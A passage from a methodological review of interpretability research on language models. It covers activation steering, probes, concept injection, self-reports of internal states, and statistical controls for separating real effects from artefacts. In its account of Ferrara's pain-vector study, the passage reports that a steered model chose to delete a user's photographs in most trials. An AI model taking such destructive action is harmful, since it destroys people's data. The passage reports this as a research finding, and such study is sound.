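Part of this delay may come from the method. She and colleagues calculated a new direction at every checkpoint, and the early ones were mostly noise, so steering may have failed because the directions were poor. ChatGPT scored the anger in each reply out of 10, using a reply from the steered final model as the example of a 10. This favours checkpoints whose replies resemble the final model's.

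*Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) followed the geometric structure of activations during fine-tuning. In three models, this structure changed substantially while the rate of refusing harmful prompts stayed near 2–3%. Next-token probabilities, a more sensitive measure of behaviour, were also changing. The internal change peaked at the same time as the change in these probabilities or, in several cases, slightly earlier. Much of the apparent delay therefore came from using refusal rate, a coarse measure of behaviour.

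*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) tracked a model over 13 checkpoints of reinforcement learning. The model's first-try accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, while the AUROC of a probe for one kind of reasoning error stayed between 0.798 and 0.840, a range smaller than the measurement's uncertainty. The data show no sign of a delayed internal response, though a 3.3-point improvement might involve a change too small for the probe to detect.

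### Detecting an injection before naming it

A lag over tokens can be measured within a single reply. Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about, then recorded where in the reply it named a concept. Wrong guesses, most often "apple", came after about 12 words on average. Correct answers came after about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20 and about 43 words when it was at layer 35. According to another language model that graded the replies word by word, the decision that something had been injected came even earlier, often at the first token.

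Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects that something is unusual without identifying it, and that the right word appears later if continued steering overcomes the default guess. The order of detection and naming is weak evidence for this, because in the prompt the question of whether there is a thought comes before the question of what it is. It is better evidence that right guesses come later than wrong ones, since the wording doesn't favour either. But a model under constant steering has more chances to mention the concept the longer it writes, so correct words could come late even if the model never identifies the concept.

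In another experiment, steering stopped at the end of the prompt. The model reported injections almost as often as before but mentioned the right concept much less often, which suggests that naming the concept depends on steering during the reply. However, correct naming dropped clearly only for injections at layers 50 to 90. The timing experiment used layers 20 to 35, where stopping the steering made no significant difference, so continued steering may not explain its late correct answers.

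### How long an injected passage lasts

A response can also fade over many turns. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) had GPT-4o-mini continue its own text for 30 steps and inserted a passage at step 15. The passage came from another run of the same kind, so it seemed to belong. Kaplanski used a separate model to convert the recent text at each step into a vector, grouped the vectors into 12 clusters, and checked whether each run ended in the same cluster as a matching run without the insertion. These measurements use only the text, so they track GPT-4o-mini's behaviour over time but not its activations.

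Language models choose words partly at random, so two runs can end in different clusters even without any insertion. This happened 34.7% of the time, which is the baseline for random switching.

| Tokens inserted | 20 | 50 | 120 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ended in a different cluster | 42% | 51% | 63% | 62% | 67% |
| Percentage points above the floor | 7 | 16 | 28 | 27 | 32 |
| Jumped at insertion and stayed | 4% | 7% | 9% | 13% | 16% |

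The first row alone overstates the effect of the tokens. Half of the runs switched with about 50 tokens, but most of that switching would have happened anyway. Kaplanski also notes that the excess over the floor never reached 50 percentage points, but that is a demanding test because 85% of runs would have to switch.

At 400 tokens, 69 of the 200 runs changed cluster when Kaplanski inserted the passage. By the end, 32 of those were still in the new cluster, 13 had returned to the old one and 24 had moved somewhere else. The measurement accounts for part of the initial jump, because the text Kaplanski converted into a vector included the inserted passage.

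The fading depended heavily on how much earlier text stayed in the model's context. In these runs, the loop kept only the latest 12,000 characters, so the passage dropped out of the context after 10 to 15 steps. When Kaplanski kept the whole history, about half of the runs given 400 tokens left their original cluster and were still outside it at the end. At 1,500 tokens, that share was 75–80%. Fewer runs stayed in the particular cluster they had jumped to; that share reached 51% at 1,500 tokens, with a 95% interval from 41% to 61%.

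Longer passages then seemed less likely to have a lasting effect, and only 32% of runs given 2,000 tokens stayed in the new cluster. When Kaplanski continued the runs for another 50 steps, most of the drop disappeared, with 53% in the new cluster at 1,500 tokens and 46% at 2,000. The apparent reversal in the dose-response curve was largely due to when and how Kaplanski measured persistence.

### Models that correct themselves while steered

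A response can also reverse while the perturbation stays constant. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday subjects while steering every token of the reply towards an unrelated topic. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B began an explanation of probability by discussing body positions, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability while the steering was still on.

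Llama-3.3-70B restarted in only 7.4% of steered replies, and the new attempt was better in about half of those, or 3.8% of all steered replies. Four smaller models did so less than 1% of the time. None of the 7,892 replies without steering contained a restart. The rate peaked at intermediate steering strengths, because weak steering left little to correct and strong steering made the text repetitive. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop if it noticed itself going off topic raised its restart rate to 31.7%.

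The lag might suggest that the model takes time to detect the steering internally. McKenzie and colleagues tested a simpler explanation, that the model reacts to its own off-topic text. They gave the openings of the off-topic replies to the same model without steering and let it continue. The unsteered model restarted in 7–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% for the steered model in a matched comparison, and about 95% of its corrections succeeded. The text alone is enough to trigger a restart, and ongoing steering seems to hinder restarts.

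Text doesn't fully explain how the model stays on topic afterwards. The researchers compared steered continuations in 447 cases, scored for relevance out of 100:

| Text before the continuation | Relevance |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7 |
| On-topic text of matching length, written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own correction | 54.5 |

On-topic text accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest might come from an internal mechanism, or the wording of a correction might be better context than an ordinary explanation.

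McKenzie and colleagues also identified 26 sparse-autoencoder features that distinguish on-topic from off-topic replies. Across 146 corrections, these features were 4.4 times as active during off-topic text as in replies without a correction, and their activity began to change before the model wrote that it had made a mistake. The researchers caution that this order doesn't show that the features cause the restart, because the off-topic text could separately cause both the higher activity and the restart a few words later. Setting the features to zero tested this more directly and reduced the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5%. Zeroing random features with similar activity did not reduce successful corrections. The features therefore contribute to some restarts, but about three-quarters as many still occur without them.

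## When asking or intervening creates the result

Asking a model about its internal state adds the question to its input and changes its activations, so the answer may reflect a state that wasn't there before the question. Steering carries a similar risk, because a steering vector can push the model towards a particular answer whatever the question is.

### Before and after a rating question

In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compared eight open models' ratings of their own states with probe readings taken before and after each question. The models had 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, and each held 100 ten-turn conversations with another model playing the user. After every reply, the researchers asked the model to rate "how happy you are right now" from 0 to 9, and separately asked about interest, focus and impulsiveness. They removed each question and its answer before continuing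 the conversation.

A rating was the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. If the model put 50% on 6 and 50% on 7, its rating was 6.5. The probes came from replies that the models wrote under opposite instructions, such as to be happy or to be sad. To check the probes, the researchers steered with them in both directions and had another model judge the replies. The judge picked the reply with the intended tone 63% to 97% of the time, depending on the model and the state.

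They took the main probe readings at three places:

- Before the question: the average over the model's previous reply, which is the state a rating is supposed to report.
- After the question: the token where the model's answer to the question begins.
- After an ordinary message: the token where the model's reply begins when the user's real next message takes the place of the question.

There are 32 pairs of model and state.

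| | Before the question | After the question | After an ordinary message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs where rating and probe had a significant positive association | 13 | 19 | 4 |
| Variance in ratings that the probe explained, in those pairs | 2.0% | 13.6% | 1.5% |
| Variance in ratings that the probe explained, in all 32 pairs | 1.0% | 8.4% | 0.5% |

Choosing pairs for their significance inflates the averages in the second row. The last row avoids that problem and shows the same pattern.

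The question moved the probe reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from its value after an ordinary message. A question that mentions no feelings, and asks only about the length of the previous reply, also moved it by 3.1. The researchers tried six questions, and on average each one shifted the readings towards less happy, less interested, less focused and more impulsive.

Subtracting a constant would not correct for the shift, because the question also removed most of the differences between conversations. Probe readings at the start of two consecutive ordinary replies had a median correlation of 0.50. When the rating question and an ordinary message each followed the same reply, the readings after them had a median correlation of only 0.12.

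All six questions asked for a single digit, so the shift may come from the model preparing to write a number instead of prose. The probes were trained on prose replies, so a token that leads to a bare number might score as bored or unhappy for that reason alone. In that case, "displaced" would overstate what happened to the model's emotional state, but the reading after the question still couldn't substitute for the one before it. Martorell and Bianchi also point out that the later reading comes from the same computation that produces the rating. The probe may therefore partly detect the digit the model is about to write, which would inflate the 13.6%.

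From the first turn of the conversations to the tenth, average ratings of happiness, interest and focus rose by 0.46 to 0.86 points, while the probe readings taken before the question fell by 0.33 to 0.63 standard deviations. Both rose only for impulsiveness.

### A cause that makes a poor measure

The researchers also steered the models along each probe while asking for the rating. The rating changed significantly in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 pairs and in the opposite direction in two. On average, switching from negative to positive steering changed the rating by 0.9 to 2.1 points, depending on the state. The probe directions therefore seem to influence the ratings, although the ratings are a poor guide to the probe readings in ordinary conversation.

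An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose that

rating = 5 + 0.2 × happiness + other influences

where happiness is in standard deviations and the other influences have a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Happiness then contributes 0.2² = 0.04 to the variance of the ratings and everything else contributes 1.4² = 1.96, so happiness explains 2% of the total. Steering happiness from −5 to +5 nevertheless changes the rating by 10 × 0.2 = 2 points. Steering reveals the effect by moving the state much further than conversations do. In Llama-3.2-3B, it moved the probe reading over the previous reply by 9 to 16 of its usual standard deviations.

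A rating can also respond to the state it is meant to measure and still track a different one better. If interest were among the other influences and added 0.5 points per standard deviation, the happiness rating would track interest better than happiness. The real models showed a similar pattern. After the question, a rating was most strongly associated with its own probe in only 9 of the 32 pairs. In Llama-3.1-8B, the happiness rating had an association of 0.77 with the interest probe and 0.10 with the happiness probe.

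When Martorell and Bianchi steered Llama-3.2-3B only during the conversation and stopped before the question, three of the four ratings barely changed. Steering from the question onwards produced 68% to 104% of the full effect. In this model, the ratings depend mostly on the state while the model is answering.

Some of the steering effects may come from disturbing the model in any direction. In the two smallest Llama models, the researchers also steered along 20 random directions of the same length. Steering along the probe's direction changed the rating more than any of the random directions did in only four of eight tests. In Llama-3.2-1B, one random direction changed the interest rating by 3.83 points, compared with 0.70 for the interest probe. But random pushes should raise and lower ratings about equally often, and 25 of the 27 significant changes were in the expected direction.

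Larger models' ratings didn't track the earlier state better or match the models' own probes more closely. The study used only one wording per state, and the models answered without reasoning first, so another format might work better.

### A general push towards "yes"

A model's ratings of its own state are hard to check in an ordinary conversation because nobody knows its true state. Concept injection, the method behind Lederman and Mahowald's experiments, creates a state that the researcher knows. Jack Lindsey introduced it in 2025 and reported that Claude models sometimes detected the injection and named the concept.

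Hahami and colleagues tried the yes-or-no version on Llama-3.1-8B. Without an injection, the logit for "no" was 3.96 higher than the logit for "yes". After correcting for this preference, they found that the model seemed to detect the strongest injections at the first layer with 97.3% accuracy. The correction matters because those injections narrowed the gap by only 3.19 on average, which would still leave "no" ahead.

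The researchers then repeated the injections with questions whose answer is clearly no, such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" The first-layer injections moved the answer towards "yes" by 3.22. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts for the two kinds of question correlated at 0.999 and differed by 0.01 on average. The vector had made "yes" more likely in general, and nothing in the results suggested that the model detected the injection. This may not hold for larger models, since Lindsey asked Claude similar control questions and still found detection.

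A general push towards "yes" can't help a model choose between two sentences. Hahami and colleagues injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked which injection was stronger. They then swapped the strengths, so that a preference for the first or second sentence would cancel out. With strengths of 3 and 7 at layer 3, accuracy reached 83%, compared with 50% for guessing. In another test, they injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked which one. The model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The model could do both tasks only when the concept was injected in early layers. From layer 15 onwards, accuracy in the strength test averaged 47%.

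These results show that the answer depends on where the disturbance is and how strong. But a model that tended to name whichever sentence was disturbed, regardless of the question, would get the same scores.

### Locating random noise

Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues tested for that tendency in *Language Models Recognize Dropout and Gaussian Noise Applied to Their Activations*, a paper from the AI safety non-profit LawZero. They showed a model two sentences and disturbed its activations on one of them, at every layer, without using a concept vector. They either set random entries to zero and enlarged the rest (dropout) or added random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution (Gaussian noise). Then they asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. All four models, with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters, reached about 80% accuracy or more at high enough strengths, and the two Qwen3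 models reached 100%.

In the control, a model was given two sentences, for example one about dogs and one about Montréal, and was asked which was about dogs. The disturbed sentence was the right answer half the time, so a model that always named it would score 50%. Over a range of strengths at which the models could already locate the disturbance, they answered more than 95% of these questions correctly. Within that range, a blanket preference for the disturbed sentence can't explain the location answers.

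Telling the two kinds of disturbance apart was much harder. Only Qwen3-32B showed signs of doing so without examples, and it was strongly biased toward the word "dropout". As the disturbance grew stronger, the model's accuracy rose from 96.2% to 99.2% for dropout and from about 4% to 15.5% for noise. Its average accuracy across the two kinds rose from about 50% to 57%. The evidence is better for the labels "masking" and "jitter", near-synonyms of "dropout" and "noise", because the model had almost no initial bias between them. With these labels, it identified noise correctly 89.6% of the time. Unrelated labels such as "rotation" and "permutation" didn't produce the same pattern.

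Both Qwen3 models could also learn the distinction from one or two labelled examples in the prompt. Qwen3-32B learned less well when the researchers swapped the labels, which suggests that it already partly linked the correct labels to the disturbances. This is surprising because the models' technical reports don't mention training with either kind of disturbance.

### Injected pain

A further problem is that an injected emotion changes what the model writes, so the model might infer the emotion from its own earlier words, without access to its activations. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a test designed around this possibility. The test uses a direction that Tagliabue, Dung and Berg found by comparing descriptions of pain with descriptions of fear, sadness and other experiences.

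Ferrara added the pain vector, or one for sadness or fear, while a model read and answered a neutral task. In a new turn, the model reported whether anything had changed and chose between pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional character, and nothing. Each task had several versions:

- State: the vector acts on the task and the answer again, but not on the report.
- Text only: the model sees the same transcript, including its altered answer, with no vector anywhere.
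- Sham: the researcher adds no vector at any stage.
- Random: the vector points in a random direction, with its length set to disrupt the model's word predictions as much as the pain vector does.

The difference between the first two versions is what the internal state adds to the model's own words.

The smaller models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, and a version of the Qwen model with an adapter that removes its trained denial of feelings. Ferrara tested each model with three wordings and four doses, for 36 combinations of 120 tasks each. In 35 combinations, the model never named the injected pain. In the remaining one, Llama named it in 4 of 120 trials, but also in 3 of the same 120 from the text alone.

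A count of zero in 120 independent trials is consistent with a true rate of up to 2.5%, at 95% confidence. If the state alone led to a correct report with probability p, the chance of seeing no such report would be (1 − p)¹²⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 2.5%. Adding sadness and fear gives 108 combinations. In 106 of them, the state report was never correct when the text-only report was wrong. In the other two, this happened once each, which gives a bound of 3.9%. These bounds apply to single combinations. Across all 108, there were only two such cases in 12,960 pairs of reports, so the average rate is probably much lower than the bounds. Qwen2.5-32B never named pain in 2,880 trials with the pain vector.

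The vector was strong enough to affect behaviour. When Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between deleting the user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% of trials with the pain vector, 29% with the sadness vector and none without a vector. Information about the state was also present at the point where the report begins, where a probe distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy. Its accuracy was 58% to 77% when the vector was absent and only the altered text remained.

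Ferrara also trained small adapters to report the injected state, and their reports were correct on every held-out task. But the training may have created this ability. Adapters trained on six directions correctly named five new ones at most 6% of the time with the wording used in training, and they usually labelled sadness as pain.

"Pain" may be the wrong name for the vector. When Llama completed sentences under its influence, words such as "guilty" and "worthless" became common, but words for physical pain never appeared. A model could reasonably call the state sadness instead. Ferrara's second measure partly addresses this problem because it counts any report of a change as detection. Only one of the 108 combinations produced clearly more such reports than the text-only version, with Llama reporting a change in 8 more trials out of 120.

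### Asking while the vector is on

A model might need to be in the state while it answers, so Ferrara ran another test in which the vector stayed on during the question and the report. At about the dose that Tagliabue and colleagues used, no model named pain in more than 1.9% of reports. At two and a half times that dose, Llama named it in 37.8%.

The second figure alone does not show a successful self-report. Ferrara also asked the steered model to judge the emotional tone of a neutral passage that the prompt attributed to someone else, and Llama called the passage painful in 38.3% of cases. The vector made the word "pain" more likely whatever the model was describing, much as Hahami's injections made "yes" more likely. The difference between the two rates has a 95% interval from −10.8 to 9.7 percentage points, so a modest real effect is still possible at this dose.

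Sadness and fear gave less uniform results. In 6 of 20 comparisons, a steered model attributed the injected emotion to itself more often than to the passage. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, reported fear in itself in 37.2% of cases and in the passage in 7.5%. In two other comparisons, the model attributed the emotion to the passage more often. The models' failure to report pain therefore doesn't extend to every emotion.

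The text-only version did not fully measure what the text reveals. At the highest dose, models reading their own altered answers without a vector said they were in pain in only 5 of 1,800 trials. When Ferrara presented the same answers as someone else's writing, unsteered models recognised pain in 15% to 79% of them, depending on which model had written them. This weakness doesn't undermine the negative result, because the models did not name pain more often in the state version than in the text-only one. If they had, they might still have been picking it up from the text.

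### Locating an injected concept

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, reached a more positive conclusion. They listed ten words in a prompt and added a concept vector at one of them or at none. The model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". Only the first token of the answer counted, so the model couldn't base its answer on text it had already written.

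| | Words located correctly | "None" when there was no injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

These are averages over six ways of labelling the words. Guessing among the ten positions would give 10%.

The researchers also traced the answer to two groups of attention heads. When they replaced the values of 32 heads in the middle layers, which they call gate heads, with values from a run without an injection, the models answered "none" more often. One or two heads in a later layer, which they call router heads, help determine which position the model names. In one test, the researchers gave the gate heads values from an injection at one word and the router heads values from an injection at another. The models named the word used for the router heads in 38% to 40% of trials and the word used for the gate heads in 3% to 5%.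 The prompt was the same throughout, so this is strong evidence that the reports depend on an internal signal.

The two studies differ in several ways that favour success in the second.

| | Ferrara | Zou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What changed? | Which word changed? |
| Vectors | Emotions chosen for their importance | Concepts chosen because the models located them well |
| Layer in the main tests | Middle | First or fourth, chosen for accuracy |
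| Length of vector relative to activation | 0.3 to 1.5 times | 3 to 6 times |
| Place | All of the task and answer | One word |

Zou and colleagues kept the 300 concepts that each model located best in a preliminary test, then used 100 of them in the final test. The final test used new words, but its accuracy figures still describe concepts chosen because the model had located them well. This selection doesn't account for the patching results, which concern how a model produces a report when it reports an injection.

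The injection layer can't be the whole explanation either. In follow-up tests on Llama and Qwen2.5-7B, Ferrara moved the injection to layer 8. When the models had to choose between two named states, this shifted some answers towards sadness, joy or the ocean, but none towards pain. Layer 8 is still later than the layers Zou and colleagues used, so an earlier injection might have a larger effect.

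The most important difference between the two studies is probably the question put to the model. A model can locate the changed word using only a signal that something is unusual at one position, but to report that the change resembles pain, it must also connect the content of the disturbance to the right word. Lederman and Mahowald found that models often detect an injection without identifying it, which suggests that these are separate abilities. The two studies are therefore compatible, but "internal access" means something narrower in the study where the model only has to locate the change.

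Zou and colleagues also injected random vectors of the same length, and the models named a position no more often than when nothing was injected. The researchers infer that the mechanism responds to concepts and not to disturbance in general. This conclusion seems to conflict with the LawZero work.

Their figures suggest, however, that random vectors affect which position Llama and Qwen name, even though they don't make either model more likely to name one. Llama named a position in 24.9% of the trials with random vectors. That position was correct in 6.7% of all these trials, or about 27% of the times Llama named one. Qwen was correct about 25% of the times it named one. Each random vector appeared at all ten positions equally often, so this share would be 10% if the vector didn't influence which position the model named. None of the positions Gemma named were correct.

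The option to answer "none" may explain much of the disagreement. Fornasiere and colleagues asked models to choose between two sentences, which can reveal a signal too weak to overcome a preference for "none". They also disturbed whole sentences at every layer, while Zou and colleagues disturbed a single word at one layer.

### Missing tasks and lost replies

Adding a vector often means changing other parts of the experiment too. *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* had Llama-3.1-8B answer questionnaires as 100 different people. In the prompted version, the model first wrote about an event in which it either lacked control or had it. In the steered version, it received a vector instead of doing the writing.

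Skipping the writing changed the answers even without a vector. Average fatigue on a seven-point scale was 2.21 after writing about being in control, 2.64 after writing about lacking control, and 2.65 with neither writing nor a vector. Someone who compared the steered replies with the in-control group would mistake this effect of the changed procedure for an effect of the vector. Fatigue scores may have risen because some of the questions are about describing the event, which makes little sense when the model hasn't described one.

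High doses introduce another bias by making some replies unusable. These are the results for steering towards gratitude, with ratings from 1 to 7.

| Steering strength | 0 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usable replies out of 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 72 |
| Average gratitude in usable replies | 3.85 | 3.97 | 4.55 | 5.72 | 6.19 |

The average at the highest dose leaves out 28 of the 100 simulated people, so the curve may not keep rising to the end as it appears to. If those 28 had given the unsteered average of 3.85, the average for all 100 would be 5.53. Filling in the three missing replies at strength 3.2 the same way gives 5.66, so the curve would turn down at the end. If all 28 had answered 7, the final average would be 6.42 and the curve would keep rising. The usable replies alone can't show which is closer to the truth, and a reply that is pure gibberish may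 have no true rating.

Steering broke replies more often than the 72% success rate reflects, because the researcher retried each failed reply once. If every attempt had the same chance of success, only about 47% of single attempts would have succeeded. For steering towards a lack of control, the researcher allowed up to three attempts, and the share of usable replies still fell from 97% at the lowest dose to 77% at the highest.

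Other ways of handling broken replies have their own problems. At the highest dose with the vector left on, between 65% and 100% of the reports in Ferrara's pain conditions had no usable category, so a second language model had to assign one. The 37.8% for Llama therefore depends heavily on the second model's classifications. Martorell and Bianchi could always calculate a rating because they used only the probabilities of the ten digits. But when they steered Gemma-3-1B along its focus probe, only 48% of its answers began with a digit, and the other answers still received ratings based on those probabilities.

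## Controls that separate coupling from artefact

Suppose an internal reading and a behavioural reading both rise with the dose. A researcher needs five premises to conclude that they are coupled, meaning that changing the internal state would change the behaviour. Each premise rules out a rival explanation for the two curves.

| Premise | Rival explanation | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| The dose varies only what it should | Something else changed along with it | Sham perturbations, zero-dose runs, comparable units |
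| The reading is specific to the concept | The probe responds to something that usually accompanies the concept | Edits to that other thing alone, readings for unrelated concepts, held-out prompts |
| The response exceeds chance | Many directions, or even an untrained network, would respond as much | Random directions, shuffled labels, untrained models, a stated noise floor, a plan fixed in advance |
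| The two readings don't merely share a cause | The dose or the context moves each one separately | Separate sessions |
| Changing the internal state changes the behaviour | The reading only accompanies the real cause | Steering or patching, matched in size |

### A clean dose

A sham perturbation follows the same procedure as the real one but leaves out the part that should matter. For a prompt, it might replace neutral words with synonyms. For steering, it can be a run with the vector's strength set to zero. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used a zero-strength run because it compared steered replies with earlier ones generated by different software. Any difference at zero strength had to come from the change of software. A zero-strength run can't be used to detect the side effects of adding a vector, because no vector is added.

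The same dose can also be larger relative to the activation in one model than in another. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, steered models towards concepts such as Paris. When they added a fixed multiple of an unscaled vector, steering seemed to work better in larger Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But the unscaled vector's length ranged from 12% to 27% of the activation's, depending on the model. They then set the vector's length relative to the activation's, as Sofroniew and colleagues did, and chose each model's layer and steering strength on some concepts before testing on others. Steering then worked at every size, and its effect rose by 0.31 in log-probability per doubling of parameters, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to +0.73, which includes zero.

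Wu and colleagues conclude that the original trend came from several choices together and that correcting any one of them removes it. When they corrected only the measure of behaviour, however, the slope was +0.22, with an interval from −0.02 to +0.62. That interval barely includes zero and still allows a moderate rise, so the evidence does not fully support their conclusion.

Doses that are equal shares of activation length may still have unequal effects. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) sets the dose as a share of the natural difference between a model's representations of clinical categories. A dose that steered an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model was 2% of that difference in Gemma-3-4B. It changed 13 of 1,624 answers there, compared with 12 for a random vector. A dose of 55% changed 118. When a study reports the number of changed answers, readers are less likely to conclude that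 a concept has no effect when the vector was too short.

### A specific reading

A probe can be perfectly accurate and still measure two things. Let T be the target concept and N some other attribute, each either 0 or 1. A score of T + 0.5N separates the two classes as perfectly as T alone, because it is 1 or 1.5 when the target is present and 0 or 0.5 when it is absent. But T + 0.5N also changes when only N changes.

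*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) tested for this with edits that change only an attribute the probe is not meant to measure. In one set of restaurant reviews, the probe's target was the reviewer's opinion of the service, and the edits reversed the opinion of the food. Klein divided the resulting change in the probe's score by the difference in score between positive and negative service reviews. A result of 1 means that the food edit moved the score as much as reversing the opinion of the service would.

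Klein trained the probes on samples in which the target and the other attribute agreed 90% of the time. The table gives the range for Qwen2.5-7B across probes whose accuracy was statistically equivalent to the best probe's.

| Target | Attribute edited | Shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 0.54–0.83 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 |
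| Sentiment of a product review | First-person wording | 0.11–0.22 |
| Sentiment of a product review | Negation | 0.03–0.12 |

Placebo edits, which swapped neutral words for synonyms, shifted scores by a median of only 0.01 to 0.06. First-person wording has no natural link to sentiment in these product reviews, so the probes depended on it only because the training sample linked the two. Training the probes on samples without that correlation mostly removed the net shift. On the restaurant reviews, though, food edits still moved individual scores up or down by a median of 0.25, compared with 0.06 for placebo edits.

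This control covers only the attributes someone thinks to edit. For a fear probe, an obvious attribute is danger. A researcher could make the scene more dangerous while keeping everyone in it calm.

Testing a direction on the prompts used to select it also overstates its specificity. In a representative model, Wu and colleagues picked the neurons that best distinguished a concept. These neurons separated the concept from other material by about six standard deviations on the prompts used to select them, but by only about two on new prompts.

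Readings for unrelated concepts show whether a probe responds to nearly everything. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) labelled sentences by sentiment, topic, tense and voice, and found that most internal features predicted only one of the four. But steering with one feature often changed several of them, so experiments that steer with a direction need to check the unrelated concepts again afterwards.

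### A response beyond chance

For steering, the usual null distribution comes from random directions of the same length. The researcher draws B of them, applies each one exactly as the real direction, and counts how many produce at least as large a response. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this formula for the p-value:

p = (1 + count) / (1 + B)

A small p means the real direction would be unusual if it were just another random one. With B random directions, the smallest possible p is 1/(1 + B), so p cannot fall below 0.05 with 19 random directions or below 0.5 with one.

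Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, steered stories towards events that change relationships between characters and used one random direction as a control. With 100 stories per condition, they could establish that the two directions have different effects, but they would need more random directions to establish that the chosen one is unusual.

Random directions often have effects. In *GEMS* (2026), three random vectors gave 4 significant results in 18 tests, where chance alone would give about one, and the effects had no consistent sign. Each test counted how many of 50 prompts moved the same way, so a significant result shows that the particular vector has an effect. To show that a concept matters, a researcher has to compare its vector's effect with the spread of effects across random vectors.

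That spread also depends on the dose and the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that three random directions had no effect at a dose below the activation's own length, but that one of them produced wrong answers at a dose above it, in 16 of 30 cases where the model would otherwise have refused. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that random vectors pushed some larger Qwen models from Chinese towards English. The random runs therefore have to use the same model and doses as the real ones.

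To get a null for a probe, researchers train a new one on randomly assigned labels and measure how well it does with no concept to find. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) gives every occurrence of a word the same random label, so a probe can succeed by memorising each word's label. The score also depends on the model. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on such a task fell substantially when the probes were applied to an untrained model.

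Another control is to compare the results with those from untrained models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found apparent responses because it didn't correct for the number of tests. In the paper's own experiment, probes for sentiment did better than chance at every layer of BERT, but the test couldn't distinguish them at any layer from probes on 100 randomised copies of the model.

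Controls that use shuffled labels and controls that use untrained models can lead to different conclusions. Wu and colleagues could read the latitude and longitude of cities from all 17 models they tested, and shuffling the labels brought the accuracy close to zero. They consider this their most robust result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* found that in Pythia-160M, the token vectors at the model's input already accounted for about 45% of the variation in places' coordinates, and still accounted for about 38% after passing through random layers. Shuffling shows that the information is present, but not that the layers computed it. Pythia's final trained layers did account for more of the variation than the random ones.

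When a test finds no response, a different check is needed. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) calculates the threshold above which a linear probe could have detected an effect, since a null result below it means little. Researchers should state this noise floor before the test, because a high one can hide the effect they are looking for, as in the largest Pythia models.

Researchers also need to fix the layer, doses and measures in advance, because trying many combinations makes a chance result more likely, just as testing many lags does. In one patching experiment, Hu and colleagues fixed six doses beforehand, including a zero dose that should change nothing, and added a random control of equal length at the full dose. A layer chosen in advance can still be a poor choice. Wu and colleagues got erratic results at a layer picked by hand, two-thirds of the way through the network,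 while selection using a separate set of concepts favoured a layer about 80% of the way through.

### A changed reply or random sampling

To separate a real change in a model's replies from random variation between samples, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, presented a four-step test at the machine-learning conference ICML:

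1. Sample k replies to the original prompt and k replies to the changed prompt.
2. Convert each reply into a vector that represents its meaning, and calculate cosine similarities between replies. The collection P₀ holds the similarities between pairs of original replies. P₁ holds the similarities between each original reply and each reply to the changed prompt.
3. Measure how much the two collections differ. Rauba and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, ω = ½KL(P₀‖M) + ½KL(P₁‖M), where M is the average of the two distributions and KL is the KL divergence. This is the effect size.
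4. Pool all 2k replies, split them at random into two groups of k, and calculate ω again. Repeat this B times to get the null distribution, then calculate p with the same formula as for random directions.

If 12 of 999 random splits give an ω at least as large as the real split's, p is 13/1,000, or 0.013. Shuffling the replies is valid because, if the change to the prompt had no effect, it wouldn't matter which prompt each reply came from. The similarities can't be shuffled instead, because many of them share a reply and so aren't independent. The random splits reuse the existing replies, so the test doesn't require sampling more.

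The effect size ω can look substantial even when nothing has changed, because it can't be negative and small samples always differ somewhat. Rauba and colleagues asked models a medical question with and without an instruction to adopt a role. For GPT-4, the doctor role gave an ω of 0.22, which was not significant, and the comedian role gave 0.32 (p < 0.001). These values don't show that the doctor role had two-thirds of the comedian role's effect.

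They expected replies to stay the same for four medical roles and change for four others, and report that only the larger models fit this pattern. Llama-3.1-8B is an exception in their table. It showed no significant change for any medical role and significant changes for three of the others, a better match than GPT-4, which changed for only two.

Testing eight roles also requires a stricter significance threshold. Rauba and colleagues recommend dividing 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.00625 for the eight roles in each model. Across nine models, 18 of the 72 p-values are below 0.05, but at least 7 of those would fail the stricter threshold.

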